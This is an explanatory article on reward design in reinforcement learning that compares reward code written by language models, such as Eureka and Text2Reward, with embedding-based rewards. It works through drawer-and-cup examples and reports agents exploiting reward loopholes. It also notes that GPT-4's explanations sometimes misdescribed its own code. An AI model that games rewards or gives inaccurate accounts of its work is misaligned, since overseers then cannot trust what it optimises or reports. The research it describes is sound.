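# Reward functions written by language models, compared with rewards from embedding similarity

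## What a reward function does and why it is hard to specify

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot controller or a game-playing program learns from the consequences of its own actions. A rule called the reward function gives the agent a number after every step, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total. Designers have to express everything they want through that number, and people find the rule slow and awkward to write by hand. In the early 2020s, researchers began trying to derive it from an ordinary sentence, using models trained on text and images.

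A robot arm in front of a cabinet might be given the instruction "open the drawer fully without knocking over the cup on top". A person understands this at once, but a training algorithm can't use it until somebody turns it into numbers. The instruction's two requirements also conflict, because a hard yank opens the drawer fastest but is also the most likely to topple the cup.

### States, actions and return

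The standard description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state $s$, which for the drawer task means the positions and speeds of the arm, the drawer and the cup. The agent takes an action $a$, such as a small turn of each motor, and the world moves to a new state $s'$, possibly with some randomness. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent may not have access to the full state. It receives an observation, such as a camera image or a set of sensor readings. Its policy, written $\pi$, is the learned rule for choosing actions.

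The reward function $r(s,a,s')$ attaches a number to each step. Training aims at the return, which is the sum of those numbers over a whole run $\tau$, with later rewards counting for less. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, write it as

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{n}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually slightly below 1. A reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 with $\gamma=0.99$ and practically nothing with $\gamma=0.5$. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

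Because a robot's policy is chosen to maximize the discounted sum of rewards, a reward that looks sensible at each step can favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose the robot receives, at every step, a reward equal to the fraction by which a drawer is open, plus a bonus of 10 for opening it fully, which ends the run. A policy that holds the drawer at 90% receives 0.9 per step, which at $\gamma=0.99$ adds up to $0.9/(1-0.99)=90$ if the run never ends. Opening the drawer fully yields about 10, so the optimal policy under this reward never does so. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the general problem that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer runs and a delayed finish.

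### Sparse and dense rewards

One could avoid that trap by giving a reward of 1 when the drawer is fully open with the cup still upright, and 0 at all other times. This is called a sparse reward because it is given only on success. It matches what the designer wants about as closely as a reward can, but it is often very hard to learn from. An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random and may never even grip the handle. Until the first success, every policy has a return of zero, so the training algorithm has no basis for choosing between them.

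A dense reward also gives credit for progress along the way. For the drawer, it might add points for bringing the gripper close to the handle, for a firm grip and for each centimetre of opening, and subtract points when the cup tilts. The algorithm can then improve gradually, but the designer has to decide how much weight to give each term. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of reward design to combining several competing aims into a single number. In its example, a humanoid robot that has to deliver a package may throw it if the reward depends mostly on the package reaching its target.

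### Reward shaping

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide learning, and it can change which policy is best. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle rider and rewarded it for driving towards a goal, without penalising it for driving away. The rider went round in circles of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with a simplified example. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Going forward and back again therefore gives a net reward of 1, so without discounting the rider can keep increasing its total reward by repeating these two steps.

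Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that closes this loophole. The designer picks a potential function $\Phi$, which gives every state a number, much as a map gives every place a height. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the discounted change in height:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

If the bicycle's successive positions have the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns $-1+3=2$, but a step back now earns $-1-3=-4$. The round trip therefore totals $-2$, the same as without a bonus.

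The general argument is short. Add up the shaping rewards over a run of $n$ steps, with the discounting, and each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{t}\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=\gamma^{n}\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right approaches zero as the run continues, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the run began. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that shaping adds the same constant to the return of every policy from a given start. Single steps around a loop may still earn a positive shaping reward, but going round the loop cannot raise the total.

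The same holds in each state. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Shaping lowers it by $\Phi(s)$ for every action, so the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that this identity holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

When runs have a fixed end, the term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ does not fade. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the remedy, which is to set the potential to zero in every state where a run can end. If $\Phi$ measures how far the drawer is open, the designer has to reset it to zero in the final state, even though the drawer is then wide open. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless one knows more about the environment.

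The theorem does not address learning speed, which was the reason for shaping. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a badly chosen potential can slow learning without limit, because it can lead the agent to explore the wrong places. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed why for a common family of algorithms that keep a table of estimated returns. Shaping with $\Phi$ has the same effect as adding $\Phi$ to the table's starting values, so a potential is in effect a first guess at how good each state is. The ideal guess would be the true optimal return from every state, but a designer who knew those returns would have little need to train an agent.

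According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), most successful robot learning has relied on plainer bonuses and penalties, which lack this guarantee. In the paper's tests on a simulated running humanoid, potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally, though it was easier to tune. The method also preserves any flaw in the designer's original reward, so if that reward didn't account for the cup, adding potential-based shaping would not fix the problem.

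### The reward design problem

If the reward that is easiest to learn from differs from the thing the designer cares about, it makes sense to keep two separate rules. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, did so in a definition that later work has taken over. One rule is the reward function, which drives learning. The other is the task metric (their term is the fitness function), which scores the behaviour that results. The best reward function is the one whose trained agent scores highest on the task metric. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, a system that has a language model write reward functions, state the goal as finding

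$$R^{*}\in\arg\max_{R}\;F\bigl(\mathcal{A}_M(R)\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ produces in environment $M$ when it trains on reward $R$, and $F$ is the task metric (no relation to the shaping reward above). The designer can query $F$ only by handing it a policy to score. To find out how good a reward function is, one has to train on it.

Singh and colleagues showed in a small experiment that the best reward function for a metric can differ from the metric itself. Their agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by one for each time step on which it is not hungry. Water adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Many of them did better than every reward function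 based only on hunger, and all of those penalized the agent for being thirsty while hungry. Performance depended heavily on the size of the penalty, peaking at 0.04 and falling on either side.

Practitioners mostly design reward functions by trial and error. In a survey by Booth and colleagues of 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function within the past year, 92% had used it on their most recent one. Ma and colleagues cite the same survey as finding that 89% called their rewards sub-optimal, but that figure is hard to trace. The survey asked about sub-optimal behaviour in the trained agent, which can have causes other than the reward, and four of the 24 respondents reported none, so the figure could be at most 83%. Seven respondents had caught an agent exploiting a loophole in the reward. The sample is small, but it suggests that experts often don't get rewards right the first time.

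In a controlled study in the same paper, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to train an agent for a version of the hungry-thirsty grid. All the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward, but 97% of the participants shaped it. For 53%, the final reward failed to encode the task, because in at least some layouts of food and water, the optimal policy under their reward did worse on the task metric than the optimal policy under the sparse one. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being fed and watered, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative amounts for the two thirsty states. This ranking of the states is plausible, but when the rewards are added up over 200 steps, the best policy is to stand at the water and keep drinking. The researchers found that 83% of participants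 graded states one at a time in this way, which they consider the main cause of the invalid rewards. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

They also found that a reward function can suit one learning algorithm and fail with another, so the choice of algorithm in the formula above matters. When they ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them performed, the ranking at $\gamma=0.99$ had almost no correlation with the ranking at $\gamma=0.8$ (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). These results all come from a single toy world, and the exact percentages may not carry over to professional roboticists. But choosing four reward values for a grid is much easier than specifying a reward for a drawer with a cup on it.

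### What a reward function can look at

A reward function also needs data about the scene. A simulator already stores this as state variables, such as how far the drawer is open, how much the cup tilts and which objects touch. The reward function can read these directly, so it can check whether the drawer is "fully open" by comparing two numbers. On a physical robot, somebody has to provide sensors or a tracking system to measure these variables.

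A camera is cheaper to set up, but it doesn't measure the drawer's position directly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 brightness values. The position has to be inferred from many pixels, whose values change whenever the light or the viewpoint changes.

One way to get meaning out of an image or a sentence is to turn it into an embedding. This is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained neural network produces in such a way that inputs with related content get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

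$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to compare what a robot's camera shows with a goal such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open".

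There are two ways to turn the sentence about the drawer and the cup into a reward. A language model can write reward code, a program that computes the reward from state variables. Or an encoder can embed the sentence and the camera image, and the agent receives an embedding reward based on how similar the two vectors are.

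## Reward functions as programs written by a language model

Before the agent's training starts, the designer gives a language model the goal in ordinary words and a description of the state variables, and the model writes a short program, usually in Python. At every training step, the program computes a numerical reward from the current values of these variables. The language model isn't used during training, though systems such as Eureka call it again after a training run to revise the code.

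A program like this takes almost no compute to run, and anyone who reads Python can check what it rewards. But it depends on state variables that something else has measured. As Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) note in *Text2Reward*, a system that generates such programs, reward code "does not need to handle perception".

### Language models that judge behaviour during training

A language model can also produce the reward itself, by judging what the agent does during training. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in *Reward Design with Language Models*. Their prompt contained a description of the task, the user's objective, a written account of what the agent had just done, and the question of whether this met the objective. A small hand-written program turned GPT-3's answer into a reward of 1 or 0 for the agent.

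One test used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. After a rejection, neither player gets anything. The researchers trained the responding player to follow a particular user's preference, such as turning down any offer below 30%. The prompt gave GPT-3 examples of good and bad decisions, but not the rule. Averaged over the preferences, GPT-3 gave the correct reward 91% of the time, compared with 67% for a conventional classifier trained on the same examples. A single example was enough if it came with a short explanation. Without the explanation, accuracy fell by about 32% on average.

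In a harder test, an agent negotiated over books, hats and balls in a style such as "stubborn" or "versatile", which GPT-3 had to infer from three example negotiations. GPT-3's rewards were correct 90% of the time. Agents trained on them showed the intended style in 80% of cases, compared with 84% for agents trained on the true reward. In a pilot study, ten people each chose a style and rated how well agents matched it on a scale of 1 to 5. Agents trained for the chosen style averaged 3.72, while those trained for the opposite style averaged 1.56.

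The researchers' own definitions of these styles were short rules that a program could check. A "versatile" negotiator, for instance, never makes the same proposal twice. With GPT-3, the user didn't have to work out the rule. Some people in the pilot asked for "polite" or "considerate" agents, and it is much less clear what program would recognise those.

The drawback is that the model has to keep answering throughout training. For the simpler games, Kwon and colleagues couldn't afford to query GPT-3 continually, so they collected its answers in batches and reused them. *DenseReward* (2026) is a more recent model of this general kind, built for robots. It takes an instruction and a short sequence of robot observations and outputs a progress score between 0.000 and 1.000 for the latest frame.

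With AI feedback, a language model instead compares pairs of observations and picks the better one, and a second neural network learns to predict these preferences and supplies the reward. In *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call all such methods implicit reward models and put embedding rewards in the same group. They classify reward code as explicit because people can read how it calculates the reward.

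### Success checks

Reward code varies in how much of the reward function the language model gets to write. The smallest useful piece is a test that returns true or false. For the drawer with a cup on top, it could be one line:

```python
return drawer_opening >= 0.40 and cup_tilt < 20
```

Ha, Florence and Song (2023), in *Scaling Up and Distilling Down*, had a language model write tests like this to sort robot data. For the task "raise the mailbox flag", the test checks whether the flag's hinge is up. A simulated robot attempted each task and tried again if the test failed. Another policy then learned to imitate the successful runs. On a set of drawer tasks, checking and retrying raised the success rate of the data collection from 1.3% to 31.8%. GPT-3 got 91.1% of the tests right. The larger of two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, got 48.3% right, and the smaller got 10.0%.

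Ha and colleagues did not use their tests as a reward for reinforcement learning, but *SEES* (2026) does. This system finds the steps at which a household robot most often fails and has the robot practise them in simulation. A language model receives the instruction, the names of the relevant objects and the documentation of the simulator's functions, and writes a success check. If $S_t$ is 1 once the check has confirmed success and 0 before that, the reward is

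$$r_t=S_t-S_{t-1}.$$

The robot therefore receives a single reward of 1, when it first succeeds. It gets no reward for hovering near the goal, unlike the policy in the previous section that held the drawer at 90%.

A sparse reward like this is normally hard to learn from, but the robot in *SEES* succeeds some of the time from the outset because it has already learned from human demonstrations and each practice run starts just before the difficult step. Three rounds of practice raised one policy's success rate on short kitchen tasks from 47.2% to 55.7%.

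### Filling in a template

A dense reward needs more than a test, and in 2023 researchers had doubts about letting a language model write one from scratch. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, wrote the building blocks by hand and let GPT-4 choose and set them. Their reward has the form

$$R(s,a)=-\sum_i w_i\,n_i\bigl(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\bigr).$$

Each residual $r_i$ measures how far a quantity is from its target $\psi_i$. For example, a residual can be the height of a robot's body minus the desired height. The function $n_i$ turns the residual into a penalty that is smallest when the residual is zero, and $w_i$ weights that penalty. People wrote the residuals and chose default weights that gave the terms roughly equal influence. GPT-4 mainly chose which terms to use and set their targets.

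It did this in two calls. The first call produced a motion description, by filling in a form with sentences such as which object the robot's palm should move close to and whether the drawer should be open or closed. The second call turned the completed form into commands that set the reward's parameters. For "Open the drawer", the essential lines were

```python
set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "drawer_handle")
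set_joint_fraction_reward("drawer", 1)
```

The first line rewards a small distance between palm and handle, and the second rewards a fully open drawer. When the researchers left out the motion description and asked GPT-4 for the commands directly, it often omitted the line about the handle. The resulting reward stated the goal correctly but did not reward the hand for moving toward the drawer.

The researchers tested the method in simulation on 17 tasks, nine for a four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a many-jointed hand. For each task, GPT-4 wrote ten reward programs, and they ran each one 50 times. The method reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a method in which GPT-4 called ready-made movements such as "close the hand". These experiments used a planner rather than a learned policy. The planner used a simulation of the robot to look ahead, and replanned the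 next few movements at every moment. A reward that is good enough for such a planner may be too weak a guide for an agent that learns by trial and error.

A template also limits what the designer can ask for. The commands for the hand include one for an object's orientation, so the designer could add the cup to the list of known objects and reward keeping it upright. But Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their design has no rewards that change over time, which rules out sequences such as "first grip the handle, then pull". A new type of robot also needs a new template.

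Perez, Proux and colleagues (2023), in *LARG², Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation*, left somewhat more to the model, GPT-3.5. In one version, GPT-3.5 wrote a function that computes where each object should end up, and a reward written by people measured each object's distance from that position. In another, it wrote the part of the reward specific to the task, while people supplied the general part, such as a bonus for lifting an object. They found this division more efficient than asking for the whole function. They tested the goal functions on 32 tasks, such as arranging three cubes in a right-angled triangle, and 87.5% passed validation. Most of the failures put an object where the arm couldn't reach it.

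### Free-form dense code

Xie and colleagues removed the template and had GPT-4 write the whole dense reward function. The prompt describes the environment as a set of Python classes. One class might represent the robot, with its gripper position and joint speeds, and another a cabinet, with the current and target positions of its drawer. GPT-4 then fills in a function that takes the agent's action and returns a number.

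The prompt also contains much human knowledge about writing rewards. It lists the usual parts of a reward for handling objects: the distance from the gripper to the object, the difference between the object's current state and its goal, a penalty for large movements, and any extra constraints implied by the instruction. It includes advice to reward the task in stages with nested if-statements. In one variant, the prompt also gives GPT-4 a finished reward function for the most similar other task.

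The researchers tested the method on 17 tasks from Meta-World and ManiSkill2, two collections of simulated robot problems that come with reward functions written and tuned by experts. On 13 of the 17, agents trained on the generated code learned about as well as those trained on the expert code, or better. On four of those, including opening a drawer, they learned faster or reached a higher final success rate. The comparison probably favoured the experts, because the researchers tuned the learning algorithm for the expert rewards and kept the same settings for the generated ones.

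Better results didn't always come from a better reward, though. For the task of opening a cabinet door, the generated code left out the last stage of the expert version, which was to bring the door to rest. Leaving it out made the task easier to learn and changed how the robot finished it.

Six further tasks involved movements that had no expert reward, such as a backflip for a one-legged robot. The researchers watched 100 attempts at each task and, without independent judges, counted between 94 and 100 as successful.

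Xie and colleagues also tested whether the freedom was necessary. They adapted the *Language to Rewards* prompt to reinforcement learning, but it worked on only two of the ManiSkill2 tasks. They then deleted every if-statement from the expert rewards, leaving a plain sum of terms. The sums did about as well as GPT-4's code on three short tasks, including lifting a cube, but failed on three harder ones. The test slightly disadvantages the sums, because nobody rebalanced the terms afterwards. Still, the result fits the idea that longer tasks need rewards that change from stage to stage.

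The researchers tested how often the code itself was faulty by generating 100 functions with an example in the prompt and 100 without. The code ran without errors for 90% of the functions generated with an example and 87% of those generated without one. The most common mistake was to use a property that belonged to a different class. Sending the error message back to GPT-4 brought the error rate close to zero.

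Code that runs can still reward the wrong thing. For ManiSkill2's cabinet drawer task, GPT-4 wrote a function, without being given an example, that adds 1 at every step when the drawer is still, whether it is open or closed. Opening the drawer earns only 0.4 per metre. The robot therefore receives the larger bonus from the start without touching the drawer, and loses it while the drawer is moving. The expert version rewards stillness only after the drawer has opened.

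A more recent design, in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025), has the language model write a dense reward along with one test for success and one for failure, either of which ends the run. The tests make the instruction less ambiguous and keep the agent from exploring hopeless situations. A person still has to think through what counts as success and failure, because the prompt describes both in words, including the geometry.

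### The drawer and the cup in numbers

For the instruction "open the drawer fully without knocking over the cup on top", a language model might write the following reward code.

```python
def reward(gripper, handle, opening, cup_tilt, w=1.0):
    d = distance(gripper, handle)       # metres
    r = 0.3 * exp(-5 * d)               # reach the handle
    r = r + 0.7 * opening / 0.40        # open the drawer
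    if cup_tilt > 20:                   # degrees
        r = r - w                       # the cup has fallen
    return r
```

With $d$ for the distance from gripper to handle and $x$ for the opening in metres, this is

$$r=0.3\,e^{-5d}+0.7\,\frac{x}{0.40}-w\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{cup tilted over }20^\circ\},$$

where the last factor is 1 if the cup has tilted that far and 0 otherwise. The first term is worth 0.3 at the handle and about 0.11 at a distance of 20 cm, so the arm earns more as it approaches. With the gripper on the handle, the reward per step is:

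| Drawer and cup | $w=1$ | $w=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, cup upright | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Half open, cup upright | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Fully open, cup upright | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fully open, cup toppled | 0.00 | 0.90 |

With $w=1$, toppling the cup cancels everything the robot gains by opening the drawer. With $w=0.1$, the reward is higher for an open drawer and a toppled cup (0.90) than for a half-open drawer and an upright cup (0.65). The two programs differ only in $w$, and both look like reasonable translations of the sentence.

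The agent maximises the total reward over a run, so with a small penalty it may topple the cup, even though an open drawer with the cup still upright scores highest in both columns. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps, without discounting, and the gripper starts on the handle. A hard yank opens the drawer in one step and topples the cup, which with $w=0.1$ earns $100\times0.9=90$. A careful pull that takes 50 steps earns about 33 on the way and 50 afterwards, or 83 in total, which is less than the yank earns. In a run of 1,000 steps, the careful pull would earn more, 983 against 900. Whether 0.1 is a large enough penalty thus depends on the length of the run, which the instruction doesn't specify.

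Even $w=1$ does not always deter the robot from risking the cup. If every available way of opening the drawer had a 60% chance of toppling the cup, the open drawer would still earn an average of 0.4 per step, more than the 0.3 for leaving it closed. If the code subtracted 1 only once, when the cup fell, yanking the drawer open would earn 99 in the shorter run. A failure test like the one in the 2025 design would be a stronger deterrent here, because toppling the cup would end the run and the robot would lose all later rewards.

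To write this function, a language model needs information that isn't in the instruction. The description of the environment has to supply the names of the variables, their units and the fact that the drawer is fully open at 0.40 m. The model's general knowledge has to supply the facts that a hand must reach a handle before it can pull it and that a fallen cup shows up as a large tilt. Current models are likely to get this right. GPT-4 did something similar in 2023, when Xie and colleagues asked it for code to push a swivel chair without letting it fall over. The code it wrote computed the chair's tilt and penalised it.

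Other choices depend on judgment rather than knowledge. The sentence leaves open whether a cup has been knocked over at 20° or at 40°, whether it counts if the cup slides off the cabinet and lands upright, and how much the cup matters compared with the drawer. Reasonable answers can differ widely. The expert code treated the swivel chair as no longer standing from a tilt of 36°, while one of GPT-4's versions applied its extra penalty for falling only beyond 72°.

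Language models have also been poor at choosing such numbers. In *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024) asked a model why it had set a walking robot's target height to 0.3 m. It answered that the value was "arbitrary" and should depend on the robot. The model may have taken the number from the form that Yu and colleagues had written for their four-legged robot, where 0.3 m is the default.

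Zeng and colleagues therefore let the model write the structure of the code but not decide its final numbers. After some training, the model ranks descriptions of the agent's attempts from best to worst, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers until the code ranks them the same way. The method uses comparisons, as AI feedback does, but still produces a readable program. In the drawer example, if only the final states count and the model ranks a half-open drawer with an upright cup above an open drawer with a toppled cup, the algorithm would set $w$ above 0.35.

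## The pipeline that produces and improves reward code

A language model can write reward code in seconds, but reading the code doesn't show how an agent will behave after training on it. The two drawer programs above differed in one number, and under one of them an agent could earn more reward by toppling the cup. Since 2023, many systems have therefore trained agents on the generated code and returned the results to the language model, which then writes a new version.

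Ma and colleagues built the best-known of these systems, Eureka, and researchers still use it as the standard of comparison. Its search runs as follows, with $F$ as the task metric:

```text
context = instructions + task text + environment code
prompt = context
best_score = -infinity
repeat N times:
    sample K reward programs from the language model, given prompt
    for each program that runs:
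        train a policy on it
        score the policy with F
    winner = the program with the highest score in this batch
    prompt = context + winner + training statistics of winner
    if score of winner > best_score:
        best_score = score of winner
        best_program = winner
return best_program
```

The researchers used GPT-4 with $K=16$ and $N=5$. They ran the whole search five times for each task, each time from scratch.

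### From the task text to code that runs

The task text can be as short as "To open the cabinet door". Ma and colleagues described the environment with the simulator's own source code, leaving out its reward function. A script extracted the part that computes the agent's observations, which kept the prompt short and the simulator's inner workings out of it. The instructions, which are the same for every task, require the reward code to use only variables that exist in the environment and to return the value of each reward term as well as the total.

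To write reward code, a language model needs state variables whose meaning it can recognise. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a robot has to turn a lock. GPT-4's first program had no working term for the rotation, because it could not find a variable that described it. The second program used one of the four numbers for an object's orientation as a substitute, and the agent learned no better. The third left out the rotation and gave a bonus of 10 when the object was close to its goal position and the gripper was partly closed, and the success rate rose sharply.

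An error in the task text does less harm, as long as the metric is right. Some of the official texts that Ma and colleagues passed to GPT-4 seem to contradict the metric. The text for DoorCloseInward describes the task as opening a closed door, but the metric requires a door-handle distance below 0.5. For DoorOpenInward, the text describes closing the door, but the metric requires a distance above 0.5. A search that keeps the programs that score best on the metric can recover from this kind of error, but a program written once from the text cannot.

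Eureka deals with faulty code by sampling 16 programs independently in each batch. Even if half of all programs crashed, the chance that all 16 did would be $0.5^{16}$, or about 1 in 65,000. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one program in the first batch ran. On 12 robot tasks, Sun and colleagues found that code failed 17% of the time for Eureka, 6% for the template method of Yu and colleagues and 48% for *Text2Reward*. Xie and colleagues had reported only 10 to 13% for *Text2Reward*, their own method, so error rates seem to depend heavily on the set-up. Crashes do little harm in any case, because a short trial run exposes them before training starts.

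### Training and scoring the candidates

The loop then trains a new policy on each program that runs, which is only practical with a fast simulator. Eureka used Isaac Gym, which runs many copies of a scene at once on graphics processors and can make learning up to 1,000 times faster. Without such a simulator, the search becomes very slow. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) estimates that a single evaluation takes hours for robots and for systems such as power grids, and that a full search takes hundreds of hours.

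The learning algorithm also has to work before the search begins. Ma and colleagues trained every policy with PPO, a standard algorithm, and used settings that the task designers had tuned for their own hand-written rewards. As in the tests of *Text2Reward*, this probably put the generated rewards at a disadvantage. It also helped Eureka, because agents had already learned the tasks with these settings. On a new task, a policy might fail because of a badly chosen learning rate, and the language model would then rewrite a reward that was fine.

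Finally, somebody has to write a task metric for the loop. For the cabinet, it is 1 if the drawer has opened by more than 0.39 and 0 otherwise. For a running humanoid, it is the distance gained at each step. A metric that only registers success gives the search little information at the start of a hard task. If all 16 policies fail, they all score zero, and the scores don't show which reward came closest.

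The scores are also noisy. Eureka trains only one policy per candidate, so a lucky run can give a mediocre reward the highest score. Ma and colleagues therefore trained five new policies on the final reward and averaged the results.

### Reward reflection

The metric shows how well a policy did, but not which part of the reward was at fault. Eureka therefore records the value of every reward term, along with the task metric, at regular points during training, and puts these numbers into the next prompt as text. This is called reward reflection. For a humanoid that had to run as fast as possible, GPT-4 had written a reward with a term for speed and a term for upright posture. The statistics included these values:

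| | Start | 3rd check | 5th check | 7th check | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed term | 1.05 | 30.09 | 101.08 | 148.37 | 204.21 |
| Posture term | 3.26 | 3.28 | 3.27 | 3.28 | 3.27 |
| Task metric | −0.05 | 2.31 | 3.20 | 3.52 | 3.67 |

The prompt adds advice on how to read such numbers. If the success rate stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole function. If a term hardly changes, the agent can't improve it, and the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If a term is much larger than the others, the model should rescale it.

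Here the posture term barely varied, and the speed term was much larger. Each term was an exponential, $e^{x/T}$, where $x$ is the speed or the height of the torso and $T$ is a constant. GPT-4 raised $T$ from 1 to 5 for speed and from 1 to 10 for posture, which reduces a speed reward of 204 to 2.9 and a posture reward of 3.27 to 1.13. GPT-4 also added a penalty for using energy. The best score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

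GPT-4's explanations didn't always match its code. In another example, a robot hand had to turn an object to a target orientation, and GPT-4's explanation described a penalty for spinning the object too fast. For a spinning speed $v$ above 5, the code subtracts $e^{-10(v-5)}$. This penalty is close to 1 just above the threshold but falls to 0.007 at a speed of 5.5, so the fastest spins receive almost no penalty. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, but each score comes from a single training run, so chance could explain the difference.

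The average score across tasks is stronger evidence that reflection helps. Ma and colleagues ran a version of Eureka that gave GPT-4 only the task metric, not the values of the individual reward terms. On the nine Isaac Gym tasks, the average normalised score fell by 28.6%, with larger drops on tasks that involve many state variables.

### What Eureka achieved

The full test covered 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine of the tasks came with Isaac Gym, such as balancing a pole and making a four-legged robot run. The other 20 needed two robot hands, for example to pass an object or open a bottle. Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with dense rewards written by the researchers who had designed the tasks.

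The Eureka paper reports that Eureka outperformed the expert rewards on 83% of the tasks. In the detailed results, it matched or beat the experts on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the headline figure seems to count ties as wins.

To average over tasks with different metrics, they used a normalised score,

$$\frac{\text{method}-\text{sparse}}{\lvert\text{human}-\text{sparse}\rvert},$$

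where "sparse" is the result of training on the task metric itself. The expert reward scores 1 on this scale whenever it beats the sparse one. Eureka's scores were 52% higher than the experts' on average. Before averaging, the researchers limited the score on each task to between 0 and 3. The upper limit matters a great deal. One of Eureka's rewards for the cabinet scored 11.98, and counting it in full would have added another 31 percentage points to the average.

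That reward also shows that such code can suit one metric but not a slightly different goal. One of its terms is $e^{20x}$, where $x$ is the drawer's opening. This term grows from 1 when the drawer is closed to about 2,400 at the required opening. If the goal also included not toppling a cup on the cabinet, a penalty of 1 per step for toppling it would make no noticeable difference.

Several comparisons suggest that the search itself contributed to these results. Two rounds of 16 programs did better than a single batch of 32, so revising programs helped more than sampling more first attempts. Eureka also clearly beat the template method of Yu and colleagues on the more complex tasks, although Ma and colleagues had built the templates largely from the experts' own reward terms. With the weaker GPT-3.5, scores fell but still matched or exceeded those of the expert rewards on most of the Isaac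 Gym tasks.

The loop can also start from a reward function written by a person. In a task where two hands pour water from a kettle into a bucket, the expert's reward led to success 11% of the time, and one round of revision raised this to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that experts are good at picking the relevant variables but less good at combining them into a reward.

The researchers' hardest task, spinning a pen between the fingers of a simulated hand, required two stages of training as well as a good reward. They first trained a policy to turn the pen to random orientations, then continued training it with the same reward on the sequence of positions that makes up a spin. A policy trained on the spinning task from scratch could not complete a single cycle.

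### The number of training runs

Each search evaluates up to $16\times5=80$ programs, and with five searches per task the total is

$$16\times5\times5=400$$

training runs per task. The five runs for the final reward bring this to 405, or 11,745 for all 29 tasks. The true number is somewhat lower because programs that crash need no training. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, so the 145 searches could have occupied it for several months.

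The expert rewards were used unchanged in the comparison. Eureka could try up to 400 rewards against the same metric used to judge the comparison, while nobody recorded how many versions the experts had tried.

Much of this effort is wasted. Li and colleagues studied a related search method that arranges the candidates in a tree and extends the most promising branches. Of 684 candidates on seven two-handed tasks, 77% neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in any later prompt. Each of these had gone through a full training run, but the results were not used to write later candidates.

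ARBO replaces the fixed procedure with a language model agent. The agent can search the complete record of earlier reward programs, scores, training curves and error messages. It keeps notes on what it thinks went wrong and writes the next batch of programs. Training and scoring run outside the agent's control, so it can't alter its own results. A simple fixed rule determines when it refines the best reward and when it starts afresh.

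With the same number of evaluations, ARBO's success rate on ten two-handed tasks was 29.9% above the mean of five other search methods. Its score for controlling a power grid was 192.8% above the mean. These percentages overstate ARBO's lead over the strongest alternative, because the mean is lower than the best result.

### Rejecting bad rewards without training

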